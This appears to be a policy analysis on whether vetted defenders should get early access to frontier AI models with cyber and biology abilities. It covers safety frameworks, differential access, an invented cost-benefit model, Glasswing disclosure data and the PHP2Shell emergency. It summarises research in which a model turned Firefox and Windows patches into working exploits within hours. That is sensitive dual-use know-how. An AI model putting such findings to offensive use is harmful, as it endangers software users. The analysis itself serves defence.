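Most thresholds mark the point at which a model's risk is too high without further safeguards. They do not specify when the benefit to defenders would justify accepting some of that risk. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards, it considers how well they work, the model's capability, the harms it could enable, and the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI discusses benefits in the framework's introduction but does not include them among these criteria.

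A rule of this kind ignores the harm of withholding a model. If a company denies a model to firms that write hospital software, it can point out that nobody misused the model. The flaws those firms would have fixed with it remain open, but the rule does not count them against the decision. Ignoring benefits does make the rule harder to argue around, since a company can always find some benefit in releasing a new product.

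Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh benefits, and its policy aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The benefits of defensive use therefore formally count in the decision. But the policy does not specify how large the benefits must be or how to measure them.

Anthropic can also count benefits that come from its own position in the industry. If it relies on a marginal-risk argument when industry-wide risk is high, the benefits it discusses may include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. It could claim such benefits for almost any release that keeps it competitive. An argument from benefits does not need the extra approval that a marginal-risk argument needs if that argument plays a major role in the decision.

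Weighing benefits could therefore permit almost anything if the company chooses which benefits count, estimates them and approves the result. This is less of a problem for defensive benefits, because they are of the same kind as the risk. When a model helps maintainers prevent attacks on hospitals, the company can compare attacks prevented with attacks enabled, without having to decide how much extra risk a better coding assistant is worth.

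OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its clause on rivals, which allows weaker safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. The company could apply that test to defenders and exclude revenue, convenience and competitive position from the calculation. The test would still need a limit, because estimates of the defensive benefits are uncertain and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to overstate them. OpenAI could, for example, weigh defensive benefits at High but keep the Critical rule absolute, so that no expected benefit could excuse a missing standard.

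### Differential access

The theory of differential access, which appeared in June 2025, makes the needs of defenders part of the decision from the start. Differential access means deliberately shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The theory has three approaches:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them.
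- **Manage Access** is for abilities of medium or higher risk. The developer gives different users different levels of access, depending on their role and how well they can protect the tool.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a criminal gang the power of a state. Only a few defenders get access. Others may get a service instead, such as a simulated attack followed by a report on their weaknesses.

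Even the most restrictive approach is meant to help defenders in some way.

A developer chooses among the approaches by considering the model, the defenders and the goal. It rates the model's skill in several areas, on a scale that runs up to the ability of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest rating because an average could hide one dangerous strength. It assesses defenders on their maturity (whether they can use the tool securely and well) and their criticality (how much depends on them). A specific goal, such as removing flaws from certain open-source libraries, then helps identify which defenders need access and whether a less powerful tool would be enough.

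The theory gives first priority to two groups: mature organisations that many others depend on, such as the makers of operating systems, and critical organisations with little capacity to use AI, such as many water and power companies. Project Glasswing's launch partners came largely from the first group, which is easier to serve. A water company without security staff has an equal claim under the theory, but it needs money and practical help as well as access.

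The theory's proponents also warn against denying access to all defenders. Attackers may use openly available models that are only slightly behind, steal an advanced model or build their own. If defenders have nothing comparable, this creates an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become more vulnerable because only attackers have adopted the new ability. The strength of this warning depends on how soon attackers can get an equivalent model. The proponents accept that developers need much better models of realistic threats before they can set the right level of access.

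#### The older idea behind it

Differential access is related to differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. The idea is that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The advice is clear when the technologies are separate, as with a vaccine and a method for making a virus more contagious. It is harder to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because attackers and defenders can both use it.

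Differential access deals with this by changing the order in which people get a technology. The older idea, differential technology development, changes the order in which researchers develop technologies, so it could be a reason not to build a dangerous model at all. Differential access takes effect once a developer has the model or expects to have it soon, so it is a weak justification for training the next, more dangerous one.

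*The Oracle's Gambit* argues that the order of access matters because a defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a working attack. If both get the same AI, the attacker's whole process speeds up more, and early access for defenders can offset this. In the paper's simulations, early access was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of cases. The estimates behind those simulations came from language models, using a method adapted from one for polling experts, so the result supports the reasoning but does not measure what happens in practice.

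*The Oracle's Gambit* adds that threshold-based frameworks do not capture this graduated control. That is only partly true of OpenAI's framework, which lists gradual release to wider groups, but as a way to establish whether users are trustworthy. It does not mention giving defenders time to install patches.

#### Tiers set by an outside body

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiered access to all AI systems, under rules set by regulators. The first tier is for learning and is open to almost everyone. The second is for research and development, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with records of each use. Four measures determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and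 demonstrated safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates.

Toh and Jain also propose a ceiling above the third tier, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. Their model thus combines vetted access with something close to a halt rule, but it does not put defenders first. A browser maintainer and an aircraft manufacturer could qualify for the third tier at the same time, even if only the maintainer planned to repair software that other people use.

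### Objections to choosing defenders

Selecting only a few defenders can give too much control to the company that selects them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can make defence narrow, impossible for others to reproduce and dependent on a vendor's private decisions. It describes verified access for a larger group, with monitoring and support, as more promising, and gives OpenAI's programme as an example. Such access makes defence less narrow, but OpenAI still decides whom to admit. Toh and Jain's regulating bodies would take that decision away from the company, though a national body may favour its own country's defenders.

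The problem is worse across borders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes countries whose adversaries attack with the best models while their own defenders can't get them because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. It also warns that a country can lose access it already has.

Project Glasswing provides some evidence of an international gap. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but concluded that the restricted release creates an asymmetry in software security between countries.

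That gap is relative, so it does not mean that the excluded firms became less secure. They may even have gained a little, since outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the code of firms with access and more in the code of other firms. Foreign users of the American firms' products also benefit when those firms fix their software. Neither effect replaces direct access for a foreign company that needs to test its own systems. The objection is therefore a good reason to widen a programme, but a weaker reason to withhold the model from every defender until all can have it.

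Another objection is that the exception could cover so many launches that the rule would rarely apply. Almost every large customer has a security team, so a company could describe a normal commercial launch as defensive deployment, and current frameworks would not require those customers to do any defensive work.

### The clauses a framework would need

OpenAI could make giving defenders access first a rule when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. A workable rule would need an entry condition, an admission test, a time limit and an exit condition.

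#### Entry condition

The framework should specify which finding starts defensive deployment, such as a conclusion that a model has reached High in cybersecurity or that the company cannot rule this out. Before giving any defender access, the company should have working protections against theft of the weights and unauthorised action by the model, since vetting defenders does little to prevent either. At Critical, the company should also have met a written standard for ending any halt and have ended it.

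The company should also have evidence that defenders can use the ability to prevent harm. Developers' cyber tests focus on attack, so it would need more tests of defensive skill, such as how often the model's patches fix a flaw without breaking the software. If a model is much better at attacking than at helping defenders, early access may not be worth the risk.

#### Admission test

Applicants should have to show that they are trustworthy and explain what they will protect. Each could name the systems it intends to examine and show that it can fix them or report the findings to someone who can. The company would give priority to organisations that many others depend on, and offer help to those without enough staff. A large customer that mainly wanted to write software faster would not qualify, however trustworthy it was. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the company's choices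 easier to challenge.

#### Time limit

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. Companies have so far decided case by case how long early access lasts, from thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon to no fixed end for Glasswing.

A fixed period of early access is easy to check but may end before users have installed the patches. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions about publishing AI weights, recommends tying early access to concrete milestones. These include tested patches, protected systems, coverage of open-source components, and support for organisations that could not otherwise release fixes. However, if progress is slow, milestones could keep everyone else waiting indefinitely. A framework could combine the two by setting a date on which the company must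 publish its progress towards the milestones and either end the restriction or give reasons for renewing it.

#### Exit condition

Developers should widen access only if defenders have met the milestones and the safeguards can withstand public use, not just because a set date has passed. Wider access changes the conditions of deployment, so it should also require a new safety assessment.

The framework should also let the company suspend access while a review group investigates if someone steals an account or the model acts outside its instructions. If attackers get an equivalent model, the company should reconsider the restriction at once, because it loses much of its purpose and many more defenders need access quickly.

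*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends a release memorandum that states in advance what would reopen the decision. It would also specify the period covered, the groups affected, and each group's chance of getting the ability with and without the restriction. If a company published the memorandum before giving the first defenders access, outsiders could compare its reasons for ending a restriction with its reasons for imposing it.

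## When does a head start for defenders lower the risk?

A head start lowers the risk when it prevents more attacks than it makes possible. To prevent an attack, a defender has to find the flaw, somebody has to fix it, and users have to install the fix before an attacker would have struck. The programme that provides the head start can also make attacks possible if the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, reaches attackers through it. In 2026 AI models found flaws much faster than people fixed them, so a programme's value probably depends more on how many flaws get fixed than on how many are found.

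### A simple model

The choice here is between giving vetted defenders a model first and withholding it from everyone outside the company that made it. The benefit of defenders first is the number of exploited flaws it avoids:

> benefit = flaws present × share found × share fixed and installed in time × share attackers would have used

The cost is the number of exploited flaws to expect from a leak, meaning that attackers get the model's abilities through the programme:

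> cost = chance of a leak × flaws exploited early

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that important software contains 1,000 flaws and defenders find 400 of them. Maintainers fix half of those, and users install the fixes in time, which removes 200 flaws. Attackers would have exploited 30% of those 200, so the programme prevents 60 exploitations. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a leak, after which attackers would exploit 30% of the original 1,000 flaws early. That adds an expected 30 early exploitations, so the programme yields a net reduction of 30.

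If maintainers fix only 20% of the flaws found, the benefit falls to 24 and the programme does net harm, even though defenders found just as many flaws as before. The break-even point is 25%. Other combinations give these results:

| Share of found flaws fixed in time | 1% chance of a leak | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +21 | −6 | −36 |
| 50% | +57 | +30 | 0 |
| 80% | +93 | +66 | +36 |

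In the formula, doubling the number of flaws found helps as much as doubling the share fixed. That stops being true once maintainers are working at full capacity. If they can repair only 80 flaws in time, the benefit is 24 whether defenders find 400 flaws or 800.

For simplicity, the model treats each flaw as a separate attack. But an attacker who loses one flaw may switch to another, and a program with ten usable flaws is still open to attack after its maintainers fix nine. Repairs therefore prevent the most attacks where defenders can remove nearly all of a system's serious flaws. The model also gives a flaw in an obscure tool the same weight as one in a web browser.

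A developer that withholds its model can still use it to find and report flaws, as Anthropic does for open-source software. Estimates of the benefit of outside access should therefore count only the repairs that the developer's own reports would not have led to.

### What defenders have found

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

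A model's severity ratings are less reliable than its detection of flaws. In Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws high or critical. By May, human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4% to be high or critical. At that rate, Anthropic expected the scan to yield about 3,900 high or critical flaws, still a large number for one model in a few months.

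OpenAI reports that its scanning tool, Codex Security, has examined more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. A count of repairs is more useful than a count of discoveries, but some of the findings marked as fixed may be minor, and the total does not separate the contribution of OpenAI's restricted models from that of its public ones.

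Neither company's figures show what share of the flaws has been found, because nobody knows the total. Ten thousand could be most of the serious flaws in the partners' software or a small fraction of them.

### What maintainers have fixed

The most detailed public record of repairs covers Anthropic's open-source scan. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the first counts of reports and patches to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) has updated them since:

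| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. The real improvement may be smaller, because the May share was probably too low. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. The November share also understates what maintainers will eventually fix, since some reports were recent and Anthropic can miss patches that projects release without announcing them.

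The backlog has still grown. Between the two dates, Anthropic added about 15,000 possible flaws to its list but made only about 3,500 more reports, and maintainers released about 530 more patches.

Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Six outside firms reproduce the flaws, judge their severity and write reports, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report others. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked, so some of those may be false alarms.

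In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calculated early on that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the first 60 days. VulnCheck sells tools for ranking vulnerabilities and so benefits from concern about backlogs, but Garrity used Anthropic's own figures.

The other constraint is how quickly maintainers can fix flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Defenders can use the credits to write patches as well as to look for flaws, but a volunteer project short of reviewers would benefit more from extra people than from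 another scan.

AI-written patches would relieve the shortage if they were reliable. The Hacker News (2026) quotes research in which, on average, 53.9% of patches written by language models failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. At that rate, a person has to check every patch, and a bad one can do harm by making users think they are safe.

#### Who owns the code

In the invented example, if 12% were the final share fixed in time, about 15 exploitations would be avoided and 30 added. This would be a poor argument against Glasswing, because Anthropic ran the open-source scan itself, and those repairs did not require giving the model to any partner. The partners mostly work on their own code, which they can change without waiting for a volunteer.

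Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it counted. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to businesses fixing their own code. This supports giving a head start to organisations that can repair the code they examine.

The Claude Security result also counts against restricted access in one respect, because those customers were using Opus 4.7, a public model. Repairs that people could have made with a public model are not a benefit of giving a few organisations a stronger one.

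### How a patch gives the flaw away

Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw it corrects, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Anyone who has not installed the update is then exposed to a flaw that attackers can study. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day, in contrast to a zero-day.

Turning a security patch into an attack used to be slow work for specialists. WannaCry, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do this work. They gave the models 18 security fixes from the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages, but removed the maintainers' tests and blocked internet access. A model succeeded if its attack could read a secret file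 through the old version but not through the repaired one.

Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes its source code as it works, and the fixes for these flaws appeared there a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. An attacker with such a model could have had an exploit before users had an update to install.

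Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview used 21 Windows patches to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and does not force a restart until day 11.

These results probably overstate how fast a real attack would follow. The Firefox tests used one component rather than the full browser, and an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But real attackers have sometimes been quick. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, about 90 minutes after an emergency patch was released on 17 July 2026.

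A patch can therefore increase attacks on people who install it late, which the simple model leaves out. The first invented example had a net gain of 30. Suppose maintainers also publish patches for another 100 flaws, but users install them too late, and publication raises the share of these flaws that attackers exploit from 30% to 60%. The 30 additional exploitations cancel the gain.

Researchers who find a software flaw keep the details private at first, to give defenders time to fix it before attackers can use it. By convention, they disclose the flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This delay helps less when a model can work out the details from the patch. Giving the largest operators the patch before publishing it helps more, because it protects many users before attackers can compare the patched code with the old code.

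#### Systems that cannot be updated

Factory controllers, medical devices and cheap connected gadgets often run software that only the manufacturer can change, or can be stopped for maintenance only at fixed times. If a device will never get fixes, the share of its flaws with a fix installed is zero, however many flaws defenders find. A patch published for other software with the same flaw makes the device less safe, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

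Owners of such systems need protections that do not depend on a patch. They can disconnect a device from the internet, require a second proof of identity to log in, or keep records that reveal a break-in. AI models can help with some of this work, for example by simulating an attack to find the weakest point. Early access to a model that only finds flaws would not help these owners much.

A head start helps more with devices that manufacturers have not yet sold. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before release. A flaw removed at that stage needs no update, so attackers can't find it by comparing the old and updated versions. Writing software in languages that prevent common memory errors goes further, because it rules out whole classes of flaw.

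### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

The value of a head start depends on how often defenders and attackers find the same flaws. Each day of delay in fixing a flaw matters if attackers are about to find it. But fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever have found prevents no attacks, and publishing the patch may even cause one.

Different defenders certainly find the same flaws. Garrity describes a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A group called AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. He also lists several flaws that maintainers seem to have patched before they received Anthropic's report. In August, two parties reported the same underlying flaw in the web language PHP on the same day.

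Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. The head of the hosting company KnownHost said the company saw attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing websites, as early as 23 February 2026, about 64 days before cPanel's public warning. Webhosting.today (2026), which reported this, noted that the date was hard to reconcile with some other public statements. If defenders had found the flaw in January, they could have prevented attacks.

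These are individual cases, and people notice when two parties find the same flaw more readily than when only one does, so the cases do not show how often this overlap occurs. Teams with similar models probably find similar flaws, so the overlap should rise as attackers' tools catch up. A repair made shortly before that happens is worth more than one made years earlier, provided that users have time to install it.

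The overlap between two searches could also help estimate the share of flaws found. If two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws, 50 of which are the same, the program probably contains about 200 (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five are the same, the estimate rises to about 2,000. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two teams using similar AI models break the second assumption because they would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the number remaining look too small.

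### How long does the head start last?

On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Only two months later, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. By 10 August, OpenAI was describing defenders' window to prepare as "narrowing".

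A rival's model does not by itself end the head start, because OpenAI and Google also blocked the most dangerous abilities in their public versions. Attackers would still have to get around those blocks, steal the weights, or find an equally capable model with published weights.

Defenders need enough time for every step, including installation. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon for thirteen days, but maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic released its first public model of the same class nine weeks after launching Glasswing. That was less than the usual 90-day disclosure period, and large organisations often take weeks or months to install updates. If attackers had gained the full abilities on those release dates, many repairs would have come too late.

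The public versions had those abilities blocked, so how long a programme stays useful depends more on how well the blocks hold than on its official end date.

### What a leak would cost

The 10% leak in the invented example is the worst case, in which attackers get everything. A thief who steals one defender's login can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account. A thief who copies the weights can use the model indefinitely, but could have tried to steal them even if the developer had given nobody access. The risk of giving defenders access therefore includes only the extra chance of theft that it creates.

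Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 9% chance of a stolen account that leads to 20 early exploitations, and an extra 1% chance of stolen weights that lead to 300. The expected number of early exploitations falls from 30 to 4.8 (1.8 plus 3), and the programme would break even if only 4% of the flaws found were fixed in time. Detecting misuse quickly can therefore change the result as much as repairing flaws faster.

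The lists of flaws are also worth stealing. As of November, Anthropic knew of no patch for about 4,450 of the flaws it had reported to maintainers. Someone who stole the reports could find targets without an advanced model. Finding flaws without fixing them therefore increases the harm a leak could do and adds nothing to the benefit of a head start. In a programme with a long backlog, that potential harm grows every month.

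Anthropic reduces this risk in its public ledger by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each undisclosed flaw. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check that it matches the details once Anthropic releases them. The security firms and maintainers who handle the full reports still have to keep them secret.

A full estimate of the cost would also include unauthorised action by an approved user's own model, which does not require any thief.

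### Repair against attack: the PHP emergency

In October 2026, maintainers raced to fix two flaws in the programming language PHP while attackers tried to exploit them. About 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

Both flaws involved memory. In one, if a request ran out of its allotted memory at certain moments, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. Nearly every request uses these parts of PHP, so a careless fix could have slowed websites down or broken the many extensions other people have written.

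The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the repair, and other sources record the attacks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory-allowance flaw while fixing another problem |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
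| 11 August | Calif reports a way to take over servers, and OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches |
| 25 October | Researchers find traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |
| 19 November | News of seven more critical fixes, one of them for an incomplete PHP2Shell repair |

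#### Why the repair took so long

Calif found a working attack within 12 days of starting its audit. Producing and releasing a fix took another 71 days, even though everyone working on security at the foundation made it their top priority from 11 August and eventually worked on it during nights and weekends.

The response was worse in the two years before that. The PHP security team had developed several possible fixes in 2024, but work stalled repeatedly because each fix had drawbacks, the team decided by consensus, it knew of no practical attack, and its few experts had other work. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The first signs of this flaw were found without AI, but the AI-assisted reports of 2026 provided proof that it was dangerous, which made people act.

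Access to a strong model was not enough either. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full impact. It also used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, which was valuable because the team received more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and mid-October. AI helped sort them, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

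#### Who got there first

The organisers gave the largest web hosts the fixes in secret before the public release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the secrecy largely held and probably saved many servers. However, EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that PHP brought the release forward after the vulnerabilities' reference numbers leaked.

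Amazon had already seen an attempt on 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. Its account, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), does not establish how the attacker knew about the flaw. If the attacker found it independently, defenders repaired it only just in time, and an earlier start would have been better. But if the knowledge came from someone involved in the repair, the defensive effort itself enabled the attempt.

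Attempts grew quickly after the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity shortly afterwards, and the headline of *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) put the number of attempts in the millions. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts in its own data. An attempt takes almost no effort, so the number of attempts does not show how many servers attackers took over.

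Confirmed damage was much smaller. The security firm Dream attributed the 25 compromised servers to what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that used AI. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to gain complete control. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) had earlier reported 24 compromised firewalls in the same case. In late October, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

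#### How much credit the defenders deserve

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. There had been no mass attacks, perhaps because early patching had removed the easiest targets, or perhaps because the flaw was too hard to use. Tsai links to a computer scientist's explanation that the attack needs successive requests to reach the same slot on a server. An attacker can arrange that on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests get in the way.

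Both explanations are probably partly right. The technical difficulty limited what attackers could do even to unpatched servers, so it would be wrong to count every patched server as an attack prevented. But the Dream case shows that skilled attackers could overcome the difficulty, and they would have had more targets if the large hosts had not patched.

The race continued after the release. At the end of October, Whittaker warned that many servers were still unpatched. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the earlier repairs had been incomplete. In the model, "fixed" should mean that a working repair is running on the machines at risk, which can be months after the first patch.

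The case supports giving defenders strong tools, since researchers proved the danger and hosts began patching before attacks became common. It gives less support to keeping such tools from everyone else, because the outcome depended on coordination among maintainers, auditors and hosts, and it doesn't show what attackers could have done with a public model.

### The missing data

The most important missing figure is the number of attacks prevented. If defenders fix a flaw and nobody attacks it, the result looks the same whether they stopped an attack or no one was planning one. Published totals of flaws found and patched are a substitute, but they do not show what share of those flaws attackers would have used. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access comes closer because it looked for extra exploitation as well as extra disclosures, but finding no extra exploitation does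 not show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

Public records are also incomplete by design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that its counts of disclosed vulnerabilities leave out any found but not yet made public. A successful programme can look inactive for months while it keeps unpatched flaws secret.

Several of the gaps would be possible to narrow:

| Missing figure | Who could supply it |
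|---|---|
| Attempts against flaws that defenders had already fixed | Operators of honeypots, such as Amazon |
| How many machines run a fix, and how soon after its release | Software makers whose products report their version |
| How many of the partners' 10,000 flaws now have working patches | Glasswing partners, through Anthropic |
| How often attackers use a flaw that defenders have already found | Firms that investigate break-ins, using dated ledgers like Anthropic's |
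| Stolen accounts, misuse by members and leaked reports | Developers that run access programmes |

The honeypot records would come closest to a count of prevented attacks. If a honeypot records an attack on a flaw that a company fixed a month earlier, the attacker had an exploit that would have worked against the company without the fix. Analysts would still have to estimate how many real targets the attacker would have reached and determine whether the published patch prompted the attack. The patch could not have prompted an attack recorded before its publication, like the one on 17 October, provided that investigators can rule out a leak.

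## Does the case for defenders first extend beyond cybersecurity?

The case for defenders first is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, because biological defences take much longer to build and a single attack could do irreversible harm. Vetted access can still help biology researchers, but only if the restrictions on everyone else last for years. The idea barely applies to automated AI research, where the main danger comes from the developer's own use of the model.

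### Why biological defence is slower

A software company can repair a flaw in days and send the repair to millions of machines. Even the difficult PHP fix took 71 days after auditors had a working attack. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to cut that to 100 days, but people would still have to manufacture and administer the doses. Detection networks and stockpiles can take years to build.

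Defensive work is also different in biology. A software maintainer finds a particular flaw and removes it, but nobody can protect people in advance against every possible disease. Biodefence researchers have to prepare for many threats without knowing which, if any, an attacker would choose. A thirteen-day head start, like the one defenders had with Gemini 4 Argon, would end before a vaccine developer gained much from it. A useful head start would have to last for years, which would amount to a lasting restriction with exceptions for trusted users.

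Failure is also harder to reverse in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks can do permanent damage, but a company can often restore a hacked server from a backup. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that the most dangerous biological abilities could lead to millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards".

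Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving a model to biodefence researchers would save 1,000 lives, and that one successful misuse would kill a million people. The programme would do net harm if it added more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with confidence. Cybersecurity failures are usually smaller and more frequent, so a developer can learn from the early ones and tighten its rules.

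### The biology thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and an upper one that mainly concerns new weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
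| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Halt development until a Critical standard exists; contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Programs that screen requests, with exemptions for trusted users; searches for jailbreaks; security controls |
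| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on early detection and response |

The companies differ most at the upper threshold, where OpenAI's framework requires a halt and Anthropic's plan extends its existing protections. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with developers making a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model.

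OpenAI's framework also calls for contributing to defence in both fields, but at the High level in cybersecurity and only at the Critical level in biology. This order is backwards, since biological defences need more time. In practice, OpenAI has begun helping defenders in biology without waiting for a Critical finding.

### Who gets access in biology

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The programme pays for vetted developers of defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the first users. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that checks orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government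 research centre, is looking for promising medical treatments, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work.

Other programmes cover ordinary research as well as defence:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Vetted teams from any country that are building defensive tools | Free use of GPT-Rosalind |
| Government access (OpenAI) | Selected US and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions | GPT-Rosalind |
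| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations whose research fits their mission | OpenAI's general models for biological work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

Only the first two are clearly defensive deployment. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among the approved uses, but also drug development, regulatory work and supervised teaching. Applicants must prove their identity, put someone in charge of preventing misuse by their staff, and report suspected unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted version of the company's services. The company considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting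 them.

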